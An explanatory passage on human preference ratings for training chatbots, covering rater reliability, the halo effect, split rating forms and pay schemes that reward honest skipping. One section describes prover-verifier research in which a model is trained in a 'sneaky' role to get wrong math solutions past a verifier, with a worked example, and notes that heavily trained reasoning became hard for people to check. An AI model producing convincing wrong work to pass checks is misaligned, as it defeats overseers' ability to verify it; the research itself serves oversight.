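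The program was given each rater's true expertise, which no company knows about real people. The experiment therefore shows how much routing could gain from perfect knowledge, but not how to estimate that expertise. Later work has attempted to estimate it. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that decide when to ask for feedback and from whom, and applies them to recommending papers and to COVID-19 vaccine testing.

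Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate raters' reliability and the rewards together. They replace β with a single trust value for each rater. This value rises for raters who agree with the rewards learned so far, moves towards zero for those who seem to be guessing, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree, which reverses their votes.

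In simulations, the program learned the right rewards in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse option, but never with one reliable rater and three who favoured the worse option. This is because, much as in Dawid and Skene's method, the program starts by treating all raters as equally reliable, so its first rewards follow the majority, and it then estimates each rater's reliability from those rewards. In tests with ten raters, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time when reliable raters outnumbered misleading ones, did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in number, and failed when there were more misleading raters.

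When most raters are reliable, reversing the votes of a misleading rater can help a lot. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to sweep an object to its target from the comparisons of four raters, one of whom was always misleading. The arm succeeded about 85 percent of the time, while its success rate stayed near zero with a standard method that trusted all raters equally. A consistently misleading rater was often more useful than one who guessed, because the program could learn from the reversed votes.

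It would be harder to make use of votes from a human rater who favours polished answers. In the last section's example, such raters chose the correct answer one time in six, so their reversed votes would be right five times in six. But that holds only for pairs in which the polished answer is wrong. When the better answer is also the more polished one, reversing their votes would turn correct ratings into wrong ones. A single trust value per rater can't handle both cases, and Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

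### Reliability weights for language models

The experiments by Daniels-Koch and Freedman and by Hosseini and colleagues used no language models or human raters. Other methods, such as reliability-aware preference learning (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025), do train language models. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this method estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* explains the motivation, attributing reward models' tendency to score length and agreement too highly largely to raters' gaps in knowledge, limited resources and biases.

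Huang, Zong and colleagues adapt Dawid and Skene's approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). They estimate a table of error rates for each rater together with the hidden "true" preference for each pair of answers, then train the chatbot more heavily on votes that reliable raters agree on.

*RE-PO* (2025) also estimates raters' reliability while training a language model. On MultiPref, the dataset with ratings from both experts and crowdworkers, it gave most of the 227 raters scores near the top and a smaller group much lower scores. The scores can't show whether the low-scoring raters were careless or were experts outvoted by the majority. Comparing the scores with the raters' qualifications would be a good test of whether such methods detect expertise or only agreement with the majority.

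Some raters may also disagree for good reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from causes such as vague prompts and different tastes in style. If a user asks for "something short about Rome", one rater may prefer a paragraph and another a sentence. A method that assumes one true preference would mark down raters in the minority.

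### Why agreement doesn't show correctness

Companies often check inter-rater agreement because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. Two independent raters who are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of comparisons, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on 100 percent, so a company that looked only at agreement would prefer them.

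*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case in educational research. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Each message could be given several of 72 labels, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of labels that two labellers both gave a message by the number that at least one of them gave it. If one chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and the other chose only "Grading", the score was 0.5.

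Agreement averaged 0.52 among the people but only 0.30 between the people and the models, which would normally count as evidence that the models did worse. Another education researcher then compared pairs of label sets without knowing where they came from. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, they chose the person's labels 51.5 percent of the time, a difference from an even split that chance could easily explain.

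On some labels, the expert sided with the models even though the people agreed with each other. The people's agreement on "Entire Lesson Planning" was 0.50, but when only one side had used that label, the expert approved 56 percent of the models' uses and 32 percent of the people's. On "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to students at different levels), the expert sided with the people, approving 86 percent of their uses and 27 percent of the models'.

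The study used only one expert, and another might have agreed with the three people. Many of the figures for single labels are based on fewer than 20 comparisons. But the study suggests how raters can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. The three people had done three rounds of practice, in which they discussed borderline cases and wrote down common rules. Such training makes raters more consistent, but if a rule is too narrow, they all miss the same things.

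Filtering out comparisons on which raters disagree, as was done in some form for the public dataset HelpSteer3, removes many careless votes, but it can also remove an expert's correct judgment. If four generalists prefer a polished but wrong diagnosis and one doctor objects, a filter that requires a large majority keeps the generalists' preference and one that requires unanimity discards the comparison, so in neither case is the reward model trained on the doctor's preference.

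## Are non-experts good judges of style and format?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a heart drug are not cardiologists. An answer they can't follow fails them even if every sentence is true, and a rater without medical training is well placed to notice that. This is the best argument for keeping generalist raters on specialist tasks, and Google used a version of it to defend its 2024 rule. Anyone can also see, without training, that an answer is in the wrong language, runs to 600 words when the user asked for 100, or contains a table that displays as a row of symbols.

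A generalist may even judge clarity better than a specialist, who can fill in a missing explanation without noticing that it is missing. But this depends on who asked the question. A generalist can judge whether an explanation is clear enough for a patient, but not whether it suits a pharmacist, who might find the same explanation slow and vague.

### Lay ratings of medical answers

Google's researchers split the work in this way when they tested Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medical questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes a form on which clinicians answered 12 questions about each answer, covering matters such as scientific consensus, missing content and possible harm. Five people with no medical background answered only two, about whether the answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was. These are the lay raters' verdicts:

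| Source of the answers | Addressed the intent | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, the model before medical adaptation | 90.8% | 60.6% |
| Med-PaLM | 94.0% | 80.3% |
| Clinicians | 95.9% | 91.1% |

The lay raters thought nearly all the answers were on topic but found some much more helpful than others, so they were distinguishing relevance from helpfulness.

Singhal, Tu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer model, Med-PaLM 2, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). Six lay raters found its answers to 140 questions more helpful and more relevant than Med-PaLM's. Physicians who scored the same answers one at a time saw clear differences on only three criteria, all in favour of Med-PaLM 2. When physicians compared the two models' answers to 1,066 questions side by side, they preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine criteria.

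Length could explain only part of this. Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than Med-PaLM's, with a median of 794 characters compared with about 566. But the lay raters in the first study found the physicians' answers the most helpful, and those were the shortest, at about 338 characters.

An answer can seem helpful and still be wrong. The form asked, for example, whether an answer enabled the user to draw a conclusion, which a false answer can also do. Similarly, readers can report how easy advice is to follow without knowing whether they should follow it. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Most participants felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice and expected little difficulty. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had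 called perfect and those experts had faulted, but only 22 answers were in the perfect group, so the test could have missed a small difference.

### Measuring clarity by what readers can do

Researchers can test whether an answer is clear by measuring whether it helps people catch mistakes, rather than by asking their opinion. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), where "legibility" means reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Because the researchers had the answer key, they could use the contractors' mistakes to measure how hard the solutions were to check.

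OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. It got more problems right, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and late in training its writing became largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to check its solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as they did when checking solutions from less heavily trained models.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to be checkable, in repeated rounds:

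1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports a way to avoid this loss by having a second model rewrite each finished solution in a checkable form, but the rewritten solutions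 had yet to be tested with people.

This is encouraging for non-experts because the verifier was a weak judge, typically trained with about a thousandth of the large model's computation, and training with it still made the model's solutions clearer. But the researchers used an answer key to determine which solutions were correct. When they rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, people did not become significantly better at checking its solutions. That result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, and the researchers say its design may have been flawed.

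A clearly written solution can also be wrong. In one sneaky solution, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution goes through the steps in order, and a rater would be right to give it a high mark for clarity. But it divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons and charges each of them $100, when three gallons are enough and each owes $75.

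### The halo effect

The same rater might also give the solution a high mark for accuracy because it reads well. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike documented in 1920. An impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were probably showing the same effect in reverse when they marked off-topic answers down on factual accuracy.

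A form with separate boxes for accuracy and style therefore doesn't guarantee separate judgements. Suppose that accuracy and layout are unrelated, and that each score is the sum of the quality in question and h times the rater's general impression. If all three vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two scores is

h² / (1 + h²)

With h = 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 even though the qualities being scored are uncorrelated. But a correlation of 0.5 could also arise without any halo, if careful writers produce answers that are both accurate and well laid out.

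To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, counts as halo only the correlation between marks that an essay's real quality does not explain. The method predicts each mark from the essay, the marker's severity and the difficulty of the criterion, then tests whether the prediction errors for different criteria are correlated. When language models did the marking, asking for each score in a separate request halved the halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time. Separate scoring is harder to arrange with people, because they remember their earlier judgments of the same answer.

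A score for a single quality can look accurate even when it only reflects an overall impression. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) used language models to mark second-language learners' writing. When GPT-4.1 gave only an overall score, that score correlated with the reference scores for complexity at 0.927, compared with 0.848 when the model scored complexity itself. According to the paper, such patterns could come from a real connection between the qualities or from a halo effect.

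Two public datasets show how this works out for chatbot answers. Raters gave each answer scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. These are the correlations with helpfulness in *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024):

| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

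The low figures for verbosity suggest that raters could judge an answer's length separately from its overall quality. However, a long answer can be good or bad, so a halo effect would not push the verbosity score in any particular direction. Coherence had less influence in the second dataset because better models had made nearly all the answers coherent.

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is harder to interpret. It means the two scores shared almost 90 percent of their variation (0.94² ≈ 0.89). Raters who checked the facts and thought wrong answers useless would produce a correlation this high, but so would raters who could not check the facts and scored correctness to match their general opinion of the answer.

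Raters rarely cite style when they explain their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found stylistic factors, such as politeness and persuasiveness, in only 5.9 percent of raters' written reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about half of the reasons contained words linked to correctness, and 31 percent contained words linked to length. These reasons aren't conclusive, though, because the experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give sensible reasons for choices they never made.

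### A reward model for each quality

A developer who has separate ratings can keep them apart during training. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers read a question, some reference passages and a model's answer, then mark three kinds of error. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases and statements that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and noted any missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error and added up the results:

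total reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness

The first two rewards apply to parts of the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model replies that it takes longer, then adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence scores +0.3 for relevance and -0.5 for factual accuracy, while the second scores positively on both. A single preference vote would have scored the two sentences together.

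The same workers also compared whole answers in the usual way. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but workers agreed more on the separate errors than on which answer was better overall. The errors were also easier to train reward models on. The reward model for completeness predicted which of two answers workers thought more complete 70.9 percent of the time, while the one for overall preference was right 57.2 percent of the time, not far above chance.

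The trained models differed less. People preferred the version trained on separate rewards in 30.5 percent of cases and the version trained on overall preferences in 24.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Training on overall preferences made the second version more factual, but also more repetitive or irrelevant than it was before. When trained without the separate reward for relevance, the model gave answers about three quarters longer because it copied out the passages. Without the reward for facts, it gave short, direct answers, many of them invented.

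These were small models by today's standards, and the workers did not need domain expertise because the passages contained the facts. For a cardiology question without passages, a company would need specialists to mark the factual errors, but generalists could still mark many of the repetitive or irrelevant phrases. Wu and colleagues didn't give their relevance model the passages, reasoning that relevance does not depend on them. They did not test dividing the work between generalists and specialists, but their method would allow it.

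### When style needs expertise

Judging some matters of style requires understanding the content. For example, one answer to the equation x² = 3x might divide both sides by x and get x = 3 in a single line, while another rewrites the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and finds two solutions, 0 and 3. A rater who has forgotten algebra may prefer the first because it is concise. Leaving out a step is good style when the reader can supply it, but the first answer loses a solution because dividing by x is invalid when x is 0. Similarly, a rater can't tell whether the tone of a medical answer is too cautious without knowing how strong the evidence is.

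Many style choices in code are hard for non-experts to judge. One example is the use of comments, which are notes that programmers write for each other and the computer ignores. Beside a line that adds 1 to a total, the comment "add 1 to the total" is useless, while one that explains why the total starts at 5 may prevent a bug. Someone who can't program may not know which comment is useful, because both lines look neatly commented.

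*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found that even programmers disagree about style. The study used 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one of four respects: how many comments they had, how far they split the work into separate functions, how readable they were, or how much time and memory they needed. The researchers recruited 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. To qualify, each had to identify correctly, for eight pairs, which snippet had more of the quality being compared. Each pair was then rated by three of them, from 0 (strongly prefer the first snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

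Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The gap was largest for comments, at 1.93, and smallest for readability, at 1.49. For comparison, if two people each picked one of the six ratings at random, with equal chances, their average difference would be

(6² − 1) / (3 × 6) = 35/18 ≈ 1.94

On comments, one expert's rating hardly predicted another's, although the experts were not picking at random and this benchmark changes if people favour some ratings over others. In one pair, the experts compared two versions of a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with many. One expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, and the other two preferred the version with few.

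The disagreement is partly reasonable. A separate group of 25 programmers said the importance of these qualities depends on the company and the project. The user's instructions may therefore be a better guide than any rater to how many comments code should have. The study included no non-programmers, so it can't show whether their ratings would have been worse.

Non-experts would probably struggle most with judging efficiency. Finding duplicates in a list by comparing every item with every other takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items and about a hundred times as many for 10,000. A program that keeps a record of the items it has already seen needs roughly one check per item. But the slower version can look simpler. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that the model sometimes chose inefficient code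 because it looked simpler.

The researchers also asked 13 language models to choose a style described in words and then choose between the two snippets. The models often contradicted themselves. GPT-5-mini's two choices matched only a quarter of the time. Qwen3-8B's matched 90 percent of the time, but it kept choosing whichever option was in the same position when the researchers swapped them. GPT-5-mini's ratings were 1.85 points from the experts' average on a given pair, but their overall spread was nearly the same as the experts', so a developer who looked only at the spread would have thought the model shared the experts' taste.

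*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found little agreement among lay raters on emotional support, even though everyone may seem qualified to judge it. Agreement was 0.27 on how far answers soothed the user and 0.26 on how far they reframed the problem, where 1 is perfect. Clinically trained experts reached 0.80 and 0.69, though on a somewhat different statistic. Training may have taught the experts to notice the same things. The lay raters may also have reported their own reactions honestly, with different people finding different words soothing.

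### A rating form for a coding answer

Suppose a user asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list of email addresses without changing the order, with an explanation for a beginner in under 100 words. Answer A uses `list(set(emails))`, sets the code apart from the text and explains it well. Answer B uses `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))`, puts the code inside a sentence and barely explains it. Both remove the duplicates, but A can change the order.

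A form could ask for six scores from 1 to 5. Everybody fills in the first three, and the last three have a "cannot judge" box:

| Question | "Cannot judge" box | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep to the word limit? | No | 5 | 5 |
| Does the code display properly? | No | 5 | 3 |
| Is the explanation easy to follow? | No | 5 | 2 |
| Does the code do what the user asked? | Yes | 1 | 5 |
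| Do the names and comments suit the code? | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Will it cope with a long list? | Yes | 5 | 5 |

A generalist who can't program gives the first three scores and ticks "cannot judge" for the others, which a programmer fills in. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) divided a medical form in much the same way. Five physicians scored criteria such as accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while ten lay people scored the same answers for trustworthiness and for how easy they were to understand and act on. Splitting the form also limits the halo effect, because the programmer's view of the code can't be influenced by someone else's clarity score, although the programmer still sees the layout.

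Merging the scores can undo all this. If the company averages only the generalist's three scores, A beats B by 5.0 to 3.3. If it replaces each "cannot judge" with a 3, A still wins by 4.0 to 3.2, and the data now contain three made-up scores per answer. A wins even with the programmer's real scores, by 25/6 ≈ 4.2 to 24/6 = 4.0, because its advantage on the word limit, display and explanation outweighs its code's failure to do what the user asked.

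Counting the correctness score twice would put B ahead, by 4.1 to 3.7. But if the form had two more questions about presentation, and A scored 5 and B scored 2 on each, A would win again by 4.0 to 3.7. It would be safer to let an answer win only if its code works, and to use the other scores to choose among the answers that do. A company that keeps the six scores separate can also train its chatbot to combine B's code with A's explanation, whereas a single vote for A would reward the bug along with the explanation.

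## Should raters skip what they cannot judge?

A "cannot judge" box is useful only if the company deals sensibly with the tasks where raters tick it. It can discard those tasks or send them to specialists. It can also remove the box and have raters judge everything, or ask for a rating anyway and attach a warning to it.

### Four rules for the same 1,000 prompts

Suppose a company has 1,000 comparisons to rate, and 300 of them need domain expertise. Generalists pick the better answer 85 percent of the time on the 700 ordinary comparisons and 55 percent of the time on the 300 specialist ones. Specialists are right 85 percent of the time in their own field. If generalists rate everything, they get 595 ordinary comparisons and 165 specialist ones right, or 760 in all.

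The middle column of this table assumes that generalists recognise every specialist prompt. The last column assumes that they recognise only 200 of the 300 and rate the other 100 as if they were ordinary:

| Rule | Correct, if raters recognise all 300 | Correct, if they recognise 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate everything | 76% of 1,000 | 76% of 1,000 |
| Skip, and discard the prompt | 85% of 700 | 81% of 800 |
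| Skip, and route to a specialist | 85% of 1,000 | 82% of 1,000 |
| Rate, and flag the rating as weak | 76% of 1,000, with 300 flagged | 76% of 1,000, with 200 flagged |

Routing gives the best ratings in both columns, but it costs more and requires specialists who are free to take the work.

Discarding raises the share of correct ratings from 76 to 85 percent, but that comparison is misleading. It removes 165 correct ratings along with 135 wrong ones, and leaves the company with no ratings on specialist prompts. If the generalists' mistakes are random, the discarded ratings still had some value. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, training helped slightly even when 45 percent of the verdicts were wrong, the same error rate as in the discarded ratings.

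Ratings from generalists add little information, though. If specialists pick the better answer 85 percent of the time, the better version's measured lead is 70 percent of its true lead (0.85 − 0.15). If generalists are right 55 percent of the time, the measured lead is only 10 percent of the true one (0.55 − 0.45). The number of ratings needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the measured lead, so a company would need about (0.7/0.1)² = 49 generalist ratings to learn as much as from one specialist rating. Even 49 ratings won't help if the generalists are choosing the more polished answer instead of guessing at random.

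Flagging lets the company decide later what to do with the ratings, though it doesn't make them any better. If ordinary ratings are right 85 percent of the time and flagged ones 55 percent, the weighting formula for votes gives them weights of about 1.73 and 0.20, so a flagged rating should count for about a ninth as much as an ordinary one. The company can also have specialists re-rate a sample of the flagged prompts, and delete all the flagged ratings if they are no better than guesses.

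Under Google's 2024 rule, GlobalLogic's raters had to add a note when they didn't know the subject, which is a version of flagging. Google gave up better ratings by changing the rule if specialists used to rate the tasks that generalists skipped. If nobody used to rate those tasks, Google gained 300 weak ratings for every 1,000 prompts in this example, which would do little harm as long as someone used the notes.

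A "cannot judge" option also has to be separate from "about the same". A rater who can't tell which of two answers gives the right drug dose may choose a tie because it seems the most modest choice. The company would then record the answers as equally good, even though one of them could poison someone.

### How sure a rater should be

Few raters are either certain or completely lost, so a skip rule needs a threshold. Let p be the rater's confidence in the answer they lean towards. If they rate, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Rating is worthwhile when this is less than the cost of a skip, which means

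p > 1 − (cost of a skip / cost of an error)

A rater should skip a question when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of skipping. This is usually called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify one. If a skip costs the company $1 and an error costs $4, a rater should give a rating only when more than 75 percent sure of it.

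A rater choosing between two answers is always at least 50 percent confident in the one they lean towards, so they expect to be wrong at most half the time. A skip option for preference comparisons therefore makes sense only where an error does more than twice as much harm as a skip.

The confidence threshold for voting should also differ between subjects. A wrong vote on a birthday poem does little damage, so a rater who is 60 percent sure can still vote. If a wrong vote on a drug dose costs $20 and a skip still costs $1, the rater should be at least 95 percent sure before voting. An instruction such as "skip if unsure" leaves raters to guess how sure they must be for each subject.

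The cost of a skip depends on what happens next. Discarding one more poem from a large collection costs almost nothing, but discarding one of the few questions about a rare disease may leave the company with no ratings on it. With routing, a skip costs the specialist's fee plus the risk that the specialist is wrong too. If the specialist is right 85 percent of the time, the threshold becomes

p > 0.85 − (specialist's fee / cost of an error)

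A generalist with a 55 percent chance of being right should therefore pass the task to a specialist if the fee is less than 30 percent of the cost of an error. In the example of 1,000 prompts, sending all 300 specialist prompts to specialists produces 90 more correct ratings, so the company pays for about 3.3 specialist ratings for each extra correct one.

### Paying raters to admit doubt

Pay per task gives raters a reason to ignore any such threshold. If they earn the same for right and wrong answers and nothing for a skip, they earn more by answering, however little they know. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) give this as the reason that workers on crowdsourcing sites answer questions they are unsure of, although they didn't test it separately. Hourly pay weakens the incentive, but time targets can restore it. If the firm counts only completed tasks, a rater who spends four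 minutes on a cardiology answer and then skips it gets no credit for that time.

Shah and Zhou propose a bonus that gives raters a reason to skip questions they are unsure about. The company hides test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and bases the bonus only on the test questions. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the confidence the company wants raters to have before they answer. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer cuts it to the minimum, usually zero.

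In the paper's example, T is one half and there are three test questions. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. When raters choose between two chatbot answers, a T of one half would never lead anyone to skip. A company could instead set T at three quarters. The bonus would then start at 33.75 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80 cents.

To see why this works, suppose a rater's bonus so far is b. Skipping the next test question keeps it at b. Answering gives b/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected bonus is p × b/T, which exceeds b only if p exceeds T. The rater doesn't know which questions are tests, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

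Any bonus that encourages raters to skip below T and answer above it has to satisfy

T × pay(correct) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skip)

Rearranging this gives

T = 1 − (pay(correct) − pay(skip)) / (pay(correct) − pay(wrong))

This is Chow's rule again, applied to the rater's losses from a skip or an error instead of the company's. A company can calculate the threshold T from its own costs, then set the pay so that raters use the same threshold.

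A bonus that adds up a payment for each test question would also satisfy the condition. With T at three quarters and a maximum of 80 cents, the company could pay 26.7 cents for each correct test answer, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. But someone who guesses every time would earn 40 cents on average. Under the multiplying bonus, the same person has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three test questions right, and so earns 10 cents on average. Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only bonus that encourages honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong.

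The multiplying bonus still pays 33.75 cents to someone who skips everything. Shah and Zhou prove that this problem has no complete solution, because if skipping everything earned only the minimum, a person who knows nothing would gain nothing by skipping and might as well guess. A company that wants honest skips therefore has to pay for them, and will also pay some people who skipped because they couldn't be bothered to answer.

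### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested their multiplying bonus in 2013 with nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers picked out photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, identified dog breeds, sorted 126 flags by continent, and transcribed number plates, blurry text and short recordings. Each task had three versions with 35 workers each, for a total of 945 sets of answers. In the ordinary version, workers had to answer everything and earned a fixed bonus for each correct test answer. The second version offered an "I'm not sure" option and the multiplying bonus, and the third also asked workers how sure they were.

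Workers in the second and third versions made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at about the same cost or less. But they also left questions blank, so Shah and Zhou checked whether the final labels were better. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they took majority votes among groups of 3 to 11 workers. The version with skipping and the new bonus usually had fewer errors than the ordinary version, often at most half as many.

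The experiments can't show whether the option to skip or the bonus made the difference, because the ordinary version had neither. This matters to companies because adding a skip button is much easier than changing how they pay raters. Shah and Zhou also call the results preliminary. Workers had only brief experience with the bonus, and the sums were small, so many may not have thought through how it worked. Using the scheme for months would test it better, because raters would have time to look for ways around it.

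The scheme also requires questions with definite answers, such as whether a flag belongs to an African country. Choosing between two good explanations of photosynthesis may be only a matter of taste. In specialist fields, a company could use pairs of answers in which an expert has confirmed that one contains an error. But it would need such pairs for every field, and raters who catch planted errors might still miss subtler ones.

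Liu and colleagues compare expert checks with repeated questions as ways to monitor raters, and study bonuses for rating preferences that have no agreed answer. They find that as the number of checks grows, a bonus proportional to a rater's measured quality approaches the ideal faster than a single pass-or-fail bonus. But raters in their model must choose an answer every time, so they can't say when they don't know.

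### Whether people know what they don't know

A bonus for skipping works only if raters have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong, and there is some evidence that they do. In the third version of the Mechanical Turk tasks, workers could mark an answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or say that they didn't know. The answers they were surer of were correct more often.

Raters don't need to know exactly how accurate they are. Shah and Zhou simulated workers who skipped whenever their confidence was below 75 percent. In one set of simulations, the workers' true accuracy varied around their stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Skipping helped about as much as when the workers knew their accuracy precisely.

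In those simulations, though, workers were as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves, but specialist answers may mislead nearly everyone in the same direction. People can tell when they don't recognise a flag, but a lay reader may not notice that anything is missing from a fluent paragraph about lung surgery. Shekar and colleagues found little link between people's confidence and their accuracy in guessing who had written an answer. In Kabir and colleagues' study, programmers missed many errors even though they could skip unfamiliar topics.

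Overconfidence can also lead raters to answer questions that the bonus is meant to make them skip. A rater who feels 80 percent sure will answer when T is 75 percent, expecting the bonus to grow by about 7 percent on average (0.80/0.75). If the rater is right only 55 percent of the time, the bonus shrinks by 27 percent on average. Repeated losses might teach raters to be more careful if the company tells them which answers were wrong.

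Raters can more easily notice that a subject is specialised than that they have misjudged an answer. A generalist can see that a question about lisinopril is about medicine, so a company could tell generalists to skip questions about drug doses, however sure they feel. The old GlobalLogic rule, which mentioned coding and mathematics, worked partly in this way. Such a rule would miss questions that look ordinary, like the chance of rolling a six in four tries. A rater who mistakenly adds up the chances has no reason to think the question needs an expert.

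A company could also have three generalists look at each prompt and call in a specialist if any of them flags it. If each recognises two-thirds of the specialist prompts, independently of the others, at least one will flag 1 − (1/3)³, or 96 percent, of those prompts. But if each also flags 5 percent of the ordinary prompts by mistake, the three together flag 14 percent. In the earlier example, specialists would receive about 100 ordinary prompts along with 289 specialist ones. The 96 percent is optimistic, because a question like the one about dice is likely to fool all three raters.

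### Answers from people who have no opinion

People give answers they have no basis for even when nobody pays them to. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions at different times. On some issues, their earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones, which suggested that many had no settled view. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research and apply it to AI ratings in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They report that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know".

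That is a good reason to let raters skip prompts, but they may also skip ones they could judge with a little effort. Suppose the raters in the earlier example skip all 300 specialist prompts and, to save time, 30 percent of the ordinary ones. Their accuracy on the 490 prompts they rate is still 85 percent, so a quality check would not reveal the problem. But if the company sends skipped prompts to specialists, the specialists now receive 510 instead of 300, including 210 that didn't need a specialist.

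Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and tracking how often raters use it, without penalising them. They point out that a high rate may mean that the task is ambiguous or the criteria unclear, rather than that the rater is at fault. A company could look for lazy skipping by comparing raters who see similar tasks. If one rater skips a third of the recipes and the others skip almost none, the cause is probably the rater.

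The comparison with surveys has a limit, because raters who cannot judge an answer may still have an opinion about it. Someone who wrongly believes that the chances of separate dice rolls add up, for example, will not tick "cannot judge".

### Unstable ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether people may bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

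The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. Most of the others were answers that people could reasonably see in more than one way, such as a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These labels depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they considered whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They also selected only cases where the scores had changed, so this count doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

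The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people were asked to score 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

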